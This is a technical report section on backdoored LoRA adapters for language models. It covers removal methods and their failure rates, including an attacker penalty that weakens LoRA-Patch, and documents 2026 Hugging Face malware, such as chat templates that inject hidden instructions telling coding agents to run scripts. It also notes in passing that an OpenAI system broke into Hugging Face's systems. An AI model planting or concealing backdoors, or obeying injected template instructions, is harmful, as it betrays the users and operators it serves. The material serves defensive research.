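A user can always remove a backdoor by unloading the adapter, which restores the base model exactly as its developer published it. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, setting every B matrix to zero stopped the backdoor completely on every model tested. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model, downloading a fresh copy has the same effect.

Removing the adapter also removes the advertised skill. Cleaning means changing the adapter, or the way it runs, so that the backdoor stops working but the skill survives. This is harder to do and to check. Researchers who test a cleaning method know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate before and after. A user normally doesn't know the trigger, so they can't tell whether the backdoor still works every time or only 7% of the time.

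### Further training on clean data

The obvious way to clean an adapter is to continue training it on good examples of its advertised task. This often fails because nothing in those examples contradicts the hidden rule. In the simplified picture used earlier, the rule adds s(a·h)b to a layer's output, where a·h is large only when the trigger is present. Let g be the direction in which changing that output would increase the error fastest. Training then changes b and a in proportion to

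−(a·h)g and −(b·g)h

On clean examples, a·h is close to zero, so b barely changes. The adapter already does its advertised job well, so g is usually small too, and a barely changes either. The rule therefore remains in place unless other changes disrupt it.

Dong and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors from three of their Trojan adapters by training them further on clean examples from OASST1. After up to 3,750 more steps, twice their usual training length, the planted keywords still appeared at a high rate. FUSION was the most resistant. They had chosen these adapters for their strong backdoors, which made this a hard test of removal.

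The results of later studies varied widely. Sun and colleagues, who built the PEFTGuard detector, cleaned one adapter that classifies film reviews. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used LoRA to plant six backdoors in each of two models. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse to help or put a secret key into code. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics adapters with five kinds of backdoor that switch off a model's safeguards, then trained them further on 300 clean examples.

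| Study | Backdoors tested | Average success before | Average success after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One, in a film-review classifier | 100% | 9.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Six, in Gemma-3-4B | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Six, in Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 65.4% |
| Huo and colleagues | Five, in Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Huo and colleagues | Five, in Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% |
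| Huo and colleagues | Five, in Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% |

The results averaged for Gemma and Qwen have a standard deviation of more than 40 points, so clean training must have nearly removed some of those backdoors and left others nearly intact.

A defender who knows the trigger can do better by training the adapter on ordinary prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. This gives training an error to correct. When Kim and colleagues did this, insults and false refusals fell to 1% or less in all eight cases, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time. This is probably because the new examples were general instructions, while the trigger activated those backdoors in requests for code.

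Cleaning is also difficult once an adapter has been merged and only the combined model is available. Training a new, clean LoRA on top usually proves too weak, as mentioned earlier, and *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* works out how strong it would have to be. In a simplified model with one layer, the new adapter's scaling factor s has to exceed

s* = (β/γ) × (σ_model/σ_new)

Here β measures how strongly the trigger pushes the poisoned model towards the wrong label, and γ measures how strongly the new adapter favours the right one, minus what the trigger can undo. σ_model and σ_new are the largest singular values of the poisoned model's weights and of the new adapter. Since σ_model is usually far larger than σ_new, the threshold is high. The paper proposes a modified training method, RoRA, that makes the new adapter learn more of the task itself, keeps it away from the poisoned model's existing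 directions and scales it up afterwards. RoRA substantially lowered attack success on several classification tasks.

### Preference training and fine-mixing

Sun and colleagues also tried two other methods on their film-review adapter.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| Further training on clean data | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.56% |
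| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Without an attack, the rate was 4.60%, because even a clean classifier sometimes assigns the attacker's label by mistake. Fine-mixing left the rate only 2.6 points above this baseline and barely reduced accuracy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Its perfect score against the backdoor is suspicious, because a model that had only lost the backdoor would still sometimes give the attacker's label by mistake. This model never gave that label on the triggered reviews, and it got more than a third of ordinary reviews wrong. It had probably learned to avoid the label whether or not the trigger was present.

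Fine-mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of the clean base model, then trains the blend on clean data. If a share m of the blend comes from the suspect model, each adapted matrix becomes

m(W + sBA) + (1 − m)W = W + m·sBA

For a LoRA, then, an even blend reduces the adapter's strength. As with merging, this can stop a backdoor from working altogether. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* reports that on the model Spark-X2.6-4B, the trigger worked 91.7% of the time with the adapter at 70% strength, 25% of the time at 50%, and never at 30%. Reducing the strength also weakens the advertised skill, but further training on clean data can restore it because the data contains that skill. This training has no particular tendency to restore the backdoor, since the trigger isn't in the data.

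This is a good result, but it covers only one adapter on one easy task, and the backdoor was not designed to survive dilution. The attackers who amplify a backdoor to survive merging could presumably make it survive mixing too.

Fine-mixing also requires clean examples of the advertised task, but a user who has a hundred of them can often do as well by training a new adapter. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, training on 100 clean examples took 69 seconds for a very small model. Cleaning makes more sense when the original adapter learned from data that the user can't get.

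### LoRA-Patch: a correction at run time

LoRA-Patch adds a correction to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while running, and leaves the weights of the base model and the adapter unchanged. It builds on earlier research showing that activations differ in a consistent direction when a model refuses a request.

To find this refusal direction, Huo and colleagues give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. At each layer, they subtract one average from the other:

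r = average of h over harmful requests − average of h over harmless requests

The method finds the model's refusal direction once for the base model alone and once with the suspect adapter loaded, then compares the two. On Llama-3.1-8B, a clean adapter turned the refusal direction moderately, and all five backdoored adapters turned it further. A larger turn is plausible for backdoors that teach a model to comply with harmful requests, but a single clean adapter can't show how much harmless adapters vary.

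The correction combines both directions. Let b be the base model's refusal direction and c the adapted model's, each scaled to length 1. The part of c that b doesn't account for is

o = c − (c·b)b

After scaling o to length 1 as well, the software changes the numbers at each of the last eight layers to

h_new = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

In two dimensions, if b is (1, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8), then o becomes (0, 1) and the correction is (1.1, 0.6). Most of the correction is towards refusal as the base model represents it, and the rest adjusts for the adapted model's representation. Preparing the correction took about 15 seconds on Llama-3-8B. The choice of layers matters, because correcting every layer reduced the model's mathematics score to zero.

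The main results are averages over the five backdoors.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

LoRA-Patch clearly beat the alternatives that Huo and colleagues tried. Pruning, which deletes the weights that seem least important, left average success at 75% or more on all three models. CROW, which trains on clean data while keeping the model's internal numbers consistent from layer to layer, left it at 72% or more. (CROW did much better in one of the tests by Kim and colleagues, cutting success on Gemma to 5%, but the model lost about 15% of its general ability.)

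LoRA-Patch was less effective on adapters for common-sense questions. The average attack success rate fell to 42% on Llama-3-8B, but only to 60% on Llama-3.1-8B and 71% on Mistral. However, the main results may understate what the method can do. When the harmless requests came from a general collection instead of mathematics problems, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell to about 23%, with accuracy at 71%.

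A backdoor that works 40% of the time is still dangerous. An outsider who knows the trigger can try again, and if every attempt had an independent 40% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model may refuse some requests every time, but rewording a request takes almost no effort. The company running the model would still need a separate filter on its answers.

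It is also unclear how much of the remaining 40% is due to the backdoor. Huo and colleagues don't report how many of the same requests the model would answer with a clean adapter, or without the trigger. They also don't test whether the model starts refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous. This could well happen, because the correction pushes towards refusal on every prompt, and mathematics problems would hardly reveal it.

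An attacker who knows about LoRA-Patch can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained new backdoored adapters on Llama-3-8B with a penalty for turning the refusal direction away from the base model's. LoRA-Patch then reduced the attack's average success rate only from 79% to 62%, compared with a drop from 79% to 35% for similar adapters trained without the penalty.

All these tests used backdoors that unlock harmful answers. There is little reason to expect the same correction to stop a medical adapter from recommending a particular brand of nasal spray, because a question about hay fever is harmless and naming a brand in the answer isn't a failure to refuse. A stronger push towards refusal might make the model decline the question, but it wouldn't make the advice impartial. If a backdoor is meant to make the model refuse to help, the correction could even strengthen it. An adapter that slants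 its answers might still turn the refusal direction as a side effect, which could make it look suspicious, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Removing a direction from the weights

Other recent methods look for the direction in which the backdoor itself pushes the model, so they don't depend on refusals in the same way. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, the defender can replace B with

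B_new = B − u(uᵀB)

The adapter can then no longer write anything along u. Whatever else it wrote there is lost too.

NEEDLE, the method by Kim and colleagues, applies this idea to the whole model's weights, so it should also work after an adapter has been merged. It assumes the defender already knows the trigger and can compare the model's internal numbers with and without it. The average success rate of the backdoors fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, and the code backdoors completely stopped working. General ability fell by less than 1%.

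The backdoor's direction overlapped with several directions involved in refusal, even when the hidden behaviour was only an insult. In one test on Gemma, removing the direction without protecting refusal led to a 14-point increase in the share of harmful requests the model answered. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions while it edits, which cut the increase to about 6 points. It did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse to help, because it has trouble separating these false refusals from real ones. Those backdoors still worked up to 15.5% of the time.

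Most users don't know the trigger. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* describes a removal method that works without it. The defender adds polite phrases such as "thank you" to 12 ordinary prompts and records how the adapter's output changes. Multiplying by B stretches these changes most along B's strongest direction, so almost any added phrase reveals that direction, and the backdoor often lies close to it. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing one direction per matrix cut the attack success rate of an adapter with three triggers from 61.8% to zero on 1,000 prompts. The method also worked on the adapter described earlier, which has two unrelated backdoors. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports attack success rates near zero from a similar one-step method on models that read images as well as text.

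The method did not fully remove every backdoor. One triggered by sentence structure still worked 54% of the time after the edit. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the original trigger still worked every time, apparently because the backdoor was spread over all eight of the adapter's available directions.

The edit can also leave part of the backdoor behind. The researchers merged a cleaned adapter into its base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, the backdoor worked on all 12 test prompts, while the same training had no effect on the untouched base model. After two passes, it worked every time on both models. The remnant makes the backdoor quicker to relearn, but only by one pass through five examples, which somebody still has to supply.

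A bigger problem for everyday use is that the method removes the strongest direction from any adapter, whether or not it has a backdoor. The researchers tried it on a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers. Its answers averaged 56 characters, compared with 141 for the base model. After the edit, they averaged 119, about three quarters of the way back to the base model. The researchers therefore recommend testing an adapter's behaviour first and cleaning only those that look suspicious.

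A stronger version removes six of the eight directions and replaces them with directions from a clean adapter. It stopped all the trigger types tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B, including sentence structure, and prevented the quick relearning. But hardly anything from the suspect adapter remains. By the usual measure of a matrix's size, the remaining part was about 1.3, compared with 9.9 for the finished adapter. A defender who has a suitable clean adapter could use that one instead.

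## Has a Trojan adapter been found in real use?

Nobody has publicly reported a Trojan adapter in real use. Before the final version of their study came out in February 2025, Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their attacks and, on its recommendation, looked through the projects listed on a vulnerability-reporting platform. They found no Trojan adapters there. Web, news and preprint searches on 6 December 2026 also turned up no case of an attacker using an adapter with a learned backdoor.

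Attackers spread malware through Hugging Face several times in 2026, and reports tend to call the result a "malicious model" whatever the method. An attacker can ship harmful code beside a model, put harmful code or instructions inside the model file, or train a backdoor into the weights. The known attacks of 2026 used code and instructions, not backdoors trained into the weights. Some reports also confuse demonstrations with attacks. Mada writes that this kind of model tampering "has already happened in the wild", but the example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers uploaded to a public hub to show that such tampering was possible.

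### Code beside the model

A model's page on the Hub is a repository, a folder that can hold scripts and other files as well as weights. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it, describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

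The repository reached the top of the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. The attack relied on OpenAI's name, fake popularity and people following installation instructions without reading the code.

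Victims had to do even less in a campaign that began in September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Some software for running models has a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets a repository supply its own Python code. If the victim had switched it on, the attacker's code ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The repository showed 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and the Hub's automatic checks had not caught it. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

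Leaving that setting off has not always stopped code from running. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's main software library that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had forbidden it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers similar flaws in the company's library for image generators. Hugging Face fixed those flaws in May 2026.

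Some attacks that use the Hub don't involve models. In late November 2026 the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages advertising fake game cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages led visitors to another site, which told them to paste a command into their computer.

### Code and instructions inside the model file

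Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a list of steps for rebuilding it. One of those steps can be a command to the operating system, so just loading the file can run an attacker's program.

The only 2026 case involving something labelled as an adapter was ordinary malware, and the harm had nothing to do with what an adapter can learn. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository called test-lora-weights, whose two files had the usual names for LoRA weights. Loading either file started a command shell, collected information about the computer and its user, and opened connections to outside servers. The repository had no downloads when Ali found it. Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged it, but it was still on the Hub in September.

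Ali found the fake LoRA during a survey for *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026). Ali and Case ran 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three hubs between late March and early May 2026, and recorded what each one did to the computer. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. Most look like tests of the Hub's defences, since 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names and 35 had no downloads. Ali and Case count only the fake LoRA and a fake Qwen2 model as real-world malware. The fake Qwen2 gave its maker remote control of the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the Hub's scanners had flagged it.

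Four scanners that read files without running them caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. This comparison favours Ali and Case's tool, since the 41 are the models that it had caught. In a separate check on 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565. Eight of those were malicious, and Ali and Case's tool caught five of the eight. Many of the scanners' misses had simple causes that a scanner's maker can fix one by one, such as a dangerous command missing from its list or a compressed file that it couldn't open.

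The November attacks used a different format, GGUF, which is popular for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains the weights, the settings and a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. Downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed all five models on 29 November, according to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

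Two of the five had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the model-loading software never reads. The attacker changed their chat templates after publishing them, so that every answer began with a command for extracting and starting the hidden program. Chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran that command, as *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out. The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are therefore downloads, and the number of infected computers could be far lower. The count of five covers only GGUF models, so it is not the total number of malicious repositories on the Hub. Ali and Case found 41, of which 29 were still online in September.

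The other three models targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the chat template added a hidden, fake system instruction to download and run a script. The effect on the victim is much like that of the Trojan agents researchers have built by training adapters, but this attacker needed only a few lines of template and no training.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues had already measured how well such templates work. Across 18 models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while performance on ordinary prompts did not measurably change. Their files passed every automatic scan on Hugging Face. Still, people can read a template, and most model files use the same template as many others. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates in the Hub's 1.8 million GGUF files in April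 2026, so a small team could review them all.

### What safetensors prevents, and why scanners miss a learned backdoor

Safetensors is a file format designed to replace pickle for storing weights. A safetensors file contains a short description followed by tables of numbers, and loading it copies the numbers into memory without running any code. The loading software rejects a file if its tables don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't add a program to the end, as was done in the GGUF attack. The fake LoRA's attack would not have worked in this format.

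The protection covers only the weights file. Scripts, configuration files and a chat template can still accompany it; Düzgün notes that the template is usually a separate file for safetensors models. Somebody could also hide a program in the least significant digits of the weights, as EvilModel did in 2021, but other software would have to extract and run it.

Safetensors does not protect against learned backdoors. A backdoor is stored as weights, just like the advertised skill, so a Trojan adapter saved in this format is still a valid file.

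Malware scanners fail for related reasons. Some compare files with the fingerprints of known malware. This could stop exact copies of a Trojan adapter once somebody had identified it, but the attacker could retrain it with a different random seed, which would change its numbers and therefore its fingerprint. Others search for dangerous commands, which the adapter doesn't contain. Ali and Case's tool runs each model on an invented input and monitors it for suspicious actions, such as reading a password file and then contacting an outside server. The invented input would almost certainly lack the trigger. Even with the trigger, a model that recommends the wrong drug only produces text, which involves the same operating system activity as producing good advice.

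In laboratory tests, weight-based detectors have distinguished a conditional rule in the weights from other abilities before the trigger appears. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody can do this. But these detectors are separate from malware scanners, and a clean malware scan is no evidence that an adapter has no backdoor.

### Are Trojan adapters rare, or do they go unnoticed?

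One explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers have easier options. A thief who persuades someone to run a script can have their passwords within minutes. The maker of a Trojan adapter has to attract users, wait for the trigger, and hope that somebody acts on the answer or has connected the model to useful tools. The three models aimed at coding agents are the best evidence for this explanation, because their maker wanted a triggered behaviour and got it without changing the weights. Cost is a weaker explanation, since Trojan adapters are cheap to make.

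This explanation best fits criminals who want quick money, as most of the 2026 attackers apparently did. It applies less well to someone who wants to slant medical advice or put flaws into one company's software over many months. Ordinary malware is a poor substitute for a backdoor for those purposes, and such an attacker would take more care not to be caught.

The other explanation is that Trojan adapters are already in use and nobody has recognized them. A script, some extra bytes or an unexpected network connection gave HiddenLayer, Düzgün, and Ali and Case something definite to find. A Trojan adapter may leave only a bad answer, which users would probably take for one of the model's usual mistakes. Even an adapter that looks suspicious might never become a documented case, because suspicions are hard to confirm. In the benchmark described in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*,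 some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

How much the silence counts for depends on how likely people are to notice. Suppose that public hubs contain 100 Trojan adapters, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being noticed and reported. The chance of no reports at all is then

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 38,000. If the chance for each adapter is only 1%, the result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the silence is unremarkable. A popular adapter that inserts a brand name whenever users mention a common illness probably belongs nearer the first case, because many people would see the result. An adapter that waits for a code word known only to the attacker might have a far smaller chance than 1%. So the lack of reports is decent evidence against large numbers of conspicuous backdoors and very weak evidence against narrow ones.

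A survey of real adapters could help separate the two explanations, provided it also measured its own detection rate. Researchers could copy 3,000 popular adapters to a private server, add some Trojans of their own, and give the collection to a team that doesn't know which ones were planted. If the team caught 80% of the planted Trojans and found no others, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 800 popular adapters was a Trojan. This figure would hold only for backdoors about as hard to find as the planted ones.

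Re-uploaded adapters are worth checking separately, because an attacker can add a backdoor to somebody else's popular adapter. Comparing the weights of a supposed copy with those of the original takes almost no computing power. Any difference is worth investigating, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as conversion to another format.

Investigations of actual harm would provide more direct evidence. After an agent leaks data, investigators could save the adapter and chat template it was using, then repeat the session with and without each of them. If routine investigations kept tracing leaks to scripts, templates or stolen passwords, that would support the view that Trojan adapters are rare. If a leak stopped only when the adapter was removed, that would point to the adapter's weights. Repeating the test with a clean adapter for the same task would help rule out an ordinary fault.

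The two explanations also imply different outcomes as hubs get better at blocking scripts and malicious templates. If attackers avoid weights only because other methods are easier, learned backdoors should become more common as those methods stop working. To detect that increase, hubs would need to start testing for learned backdoors before it happens, so that they have a baseline rate.

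## What does the threat mean for third-party personalization modules?

Anyone who uses a personalized model depends on the people who collected the training data, trained the adapter and run the finished model. One company may do all three, or the work may be split among several strangers. How it is split also determines how many people a single Trojan adapter can reach.

| Arrangement | Who controls the training data | Who can inspect the weights | Who bears the harm |
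|---|---|---|---|
| A user downloads an adapter | Its maker | Anyone who downloads it | The user, and anyone the user serves |
| An app brings an adapter for the model on a phone | The app's developer | In practice, the developer | Everyone who uses the app |
| A provider trains an adapter for each user, as in OPPU | The provider, using the user's history | The provider | Mainly that user |
| Users share pieces of adapters, as in Per-Pcs | Each contributor, for their own pieces | Whoever runs the pool | Everyone whose adapter includes a bad piece |

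People who download adapters can inspect the weights but usually know little about where the adapters came from. Chen and colleagues point out that no recognized body certifies adapters. In their survey, about 89% of adapters either had no published training data or came directly from public datasets. That figure combines two opposite cases, so it doesn't show how many adapters a careful user could trace.

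Apple let apps supply their own adapters on version 26 of its operating systems. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers could train a LoRA for the language model built into Apple devices, but needed an entitlement from Apple to deploy it. The entitlement belonged to a developer's account, and Apple left developers to evaluate each adapter, including for safety. Each adapter was about 160 megabytes, so Apple told developers to keep it on a server and have the app download it separately. Anyone who examined only the app's main package would therefore have missed the adapter.

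Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, and its last toolkit doesn't work with that version or later. The reply gave no reason, so the withdrawal is not evidence of an attack. Apps that bring their own open model can still include an adapter.

With OPPU, users can't inspect the weights, so they have to trust the provider. Outsiders might still influence the training data, for example by emailing a few poisoned examples to a user whose history includes incoming email. Such an attack would take effort and harm only one person, so it makes most sense against a valuable target.

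When users' adapters share pieces, one malicious piece can affect many people. Checking each piece separately isn't enough, because Ding showed that adapters that are harmless alone can be harmful when combined. A provider could at least record which pieces each user's adapter contains, so that it can remove a malicious piece from every adapter that contains it.

### Changing adapters on a running server

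A company that serves many adapters can load an approved list when its server starts, or add and replace adapters while it runs. vLLM, the model-serving program mentioned earlier, supports both. The vLLM developers warn in *LoRA Adapters* that changing adapters on a running server carries security risks and should not be allowed in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. An optional plugin downloads an adapter from chosen Hugging Face repositories the first time a request names it. The developers call such remote downloads insecure and unsuitable for production. The serving system described in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* can also load adapters from Hugging Face without a restart.

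Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running AI systems, demonstrated the risk with Kaplan's email backdoor. It loaded the adapter into a running vLLM server and tried four prompts. The backdoor activated on the two prompts that contained confidential drug data but not on the two ordinary ones. Red Hat then unloaded the adapter, which left only the clean base model on the server, so an investigator who later examined only the loaded model would find nothing wrong.

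An intruder who adds an adapter under a new name affects only requests for that name. Replacing an existing adapter is more dangerous. vLLM can swap in new weights under the same name, a feature meant for training systems that keep updating an adapter. Customers would keep requesting the adapter they know but get the intruder's version.

Red Hat recommends leaving these live changes switched off, loading approved adapters at startup and restricting who can connect to the server. This keeps out unapproved adapters, but a Trojan adapter that staff have approved would still load. Red Hat's network rule for the model server covers only incoming connections, so it wouldn't have stopped the email in the demonstration from going out.

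### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans every file each time somebody changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. One of its own three scans compares files with known malware, another looks for harmful code in pickle files, and the third searches for passwords and keys uploaded by mistake.

Hugging Face also shows scan results from two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its findings would appear there too. Cisco has committed to scanning every public file. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says the company's scanner looks for models that run code while loading. It also reports that some malicious models on the Hub have no "dangerous" label, while some harmless ones do.

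These checks are useful against ordinary malware, though attackers can evade them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes attackers who uploaded a slightly different version of their malware about every 15 minutes to avoid matching known files. The checks also miss learned backdoors.

New ownership may not change this. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder, but he does not announce any vetting of what their models have learned.

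### Which precautions help

OWASP warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of its list of risks for language models, that a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise a sound base model, either through merging or when a server loads it. In one scenario, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and tampers with an adapter intended for a model on people's devices. OWASP calls the result hidden "malicious code", which is misleading for a learned backdoor and could lead readers to expect a malware scan to find it.

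Newer government guidance covers AI supply chains more broadly. Australia published it in October 2025 and revised it the following March with partner agencies from seven other countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) names data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services among the parts an organization has to manage. An adapter could reasonably count as a model, or as part of a service if a provider runs it. TechInformed reports that the agencies want organizations to turn the risks into questions and requirements for their suppliers. A customer could ask who trained an adapter, on what data, and who can replace it after approval.

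The most effective precaution is to train the adapter oneself, because then no stranger can choose every training example and test a backdoor before publishing the adapter. An adapter trained on a public dataset can still acquire a backdoor, since about a dozen poisoned examples were enough in some of the experiments described earlier. Private examples written by trusted staff are much safer.

Published training data gives users limited assurance that an adapter is safe. They can search the data for odd answers, but an attacker can publish clean data and train on something else. Retraining wouldn't show whether this happened, because even two runs on the same data produce different weights if their random seeds differ. Published data is mainly useful because it lets users train their own adapter instead of using the maker's file.

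A digital signature lets a user check that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it. The publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. The user's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Google (2025) worked with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer to release a tool for signing models, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025.

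Signing protects users if somebody alters a file on the hub. This is a realistic concern, since Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face* reports that an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face's data processing systems in July 2026. A signature also exposes an altered copy of somebody else's adapter, provided the user knows whose signature to expect. But a signature proves only who published the file, not that the file is safe, and the maker of a Trojan adapter can sign it too. Signatures don't yet record where the training data came from, though OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind the signing standard, plans to add this.

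Version pinning means recording the hash of a tested version and refusing any other. According to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the attacker changed the chat templates of the two malicious GGUF models on 26 November, 12 days after the first upload and 10 days after the second. Users who had pinned the original versions, including their templates, would not have received the change. Pinning offers no protection if the tested version already contains a working backdoor.

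Testing works best when the tester can guess the trigger from the adapter's job. Red Hat suggests supplementing the usual accuracy tests with prompts that contain confidential-looking data and prompts that should not make the model use any tool. A test with invented drug results would have exposed the email backdoor, as long as the tester had connected an email tool and checked what the model sent, since the model's answers alone would not have revealed it.

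As with merged adapters, the tester should use the exact combination that will be deployed, including the version of the base model and the chat template. Results under one performance setting may not hold under another. For example, vLLM lets operators apply an adapter to only some kinds of matrix, which could weaken a backdoor or the advertised skill.

The limits on tools discussed earlier still help when all other precautions have failed. They don't protect someone who believes a bad answer, so they are most valuable for agents.

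### When the base model contains the backdoor

Training one's own adapter is much less useful if the base model is already compromised, because a clean LoRA tends to leave an existing backdoor working. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that does nothing until the user customizes the model.

They worked with image classifiers and a method called visual prompt learning, in which the user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels to put around every picture. With the right border, a model trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object can sort pictures into a new set of categories. The border serves a similar purpose to an adapter, but it changes the model's input instead of its weights.

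The attacker supplies the model but never sees the user's border, so the attacker first trains a substitute border on similar pictures. The attacker then trains the model to give the wrong answer when a picture has both the border and a small white square, using other training examples to preserve the model's normal abilities. The attacker then repeats both steps.

The table shows results for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, after the user adapted it to recognize ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The attacker wanted the model to classify every picture with the white square as a car.

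| Model supplied | Pictures with the square classed as cars | Accuracy on the new task | Accuracy on the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.4% | 51.6% | 76.2% |
| Backdoored | 98.7% | 91.0% | 72.0% |

Before customization, the white square had no visible effect, so testing the base model with the real trigger would not have revealed the backdoor. Backdoored models put 0.1% of the marked pictures in the category the attacker would later use, the same as clean models and about the rate expected with 1,000 equally common categories.

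However, the backdoored model's accuracy on the original task was four points lower than the original model's, which a user could have noticed by checking the published score. On the new task, it did far better than the clean model because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures, and a user would probably welcome that improvement.

Yang and colleagues ran their three detectors after adding the border, and two still passed all six backdoored models. The third reliably caught only one of the three model types. Waiting until after customization to run these detectors would therefore not have solved the problem, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says existing detectors fail because they examine the model while the backdoor is dormant.

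BadBone's relevance to language models is uncertain, since Yang and colleagues tested neither language models nor LoRAs. The attacker also needs a good idea of the user's task. When the researchers prepared the attack with photographs of faces instead of animals and vehicles, it still worked 79% of the time, but the customized model classified only 11.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, little better than guessing among ten categories. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems. The attack is still a good reason to get the base model directly from its developer, check its signature or hash, and test the customized model as well as the base.

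### A clinic chooses an adapter

Suppose a small clinic wants a language model to draft replies to patients' routine messages. A nurse will read every draft before sending it. The clinic can use a base model from a well-known developer as it is, add a popular medical adapter, or train its own. The clinic and its figures are invented, but the decision is based on results from real experiments.

The clinic has 600 old messages with good replies by its staff. It removes names and other identifying details, sets aside 100 for testing and trains a LoRA on the other 500. That should be enough to try, since Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. The nurse then judges the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

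| Model | Usable drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 71 |
| With the popular adapter | 83 |
| With the clinic's own adapter | 81 |

The clinic's own adapter is probably a real improvement on the base model. Suppose the two differed on 16 messages and the adapter did better on 13 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But the clinic has no good evidence that the stranger's popular adapter is better than its own. Suppose those two differed on 14 messages and the popular one did better on 8. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 79% of the time.

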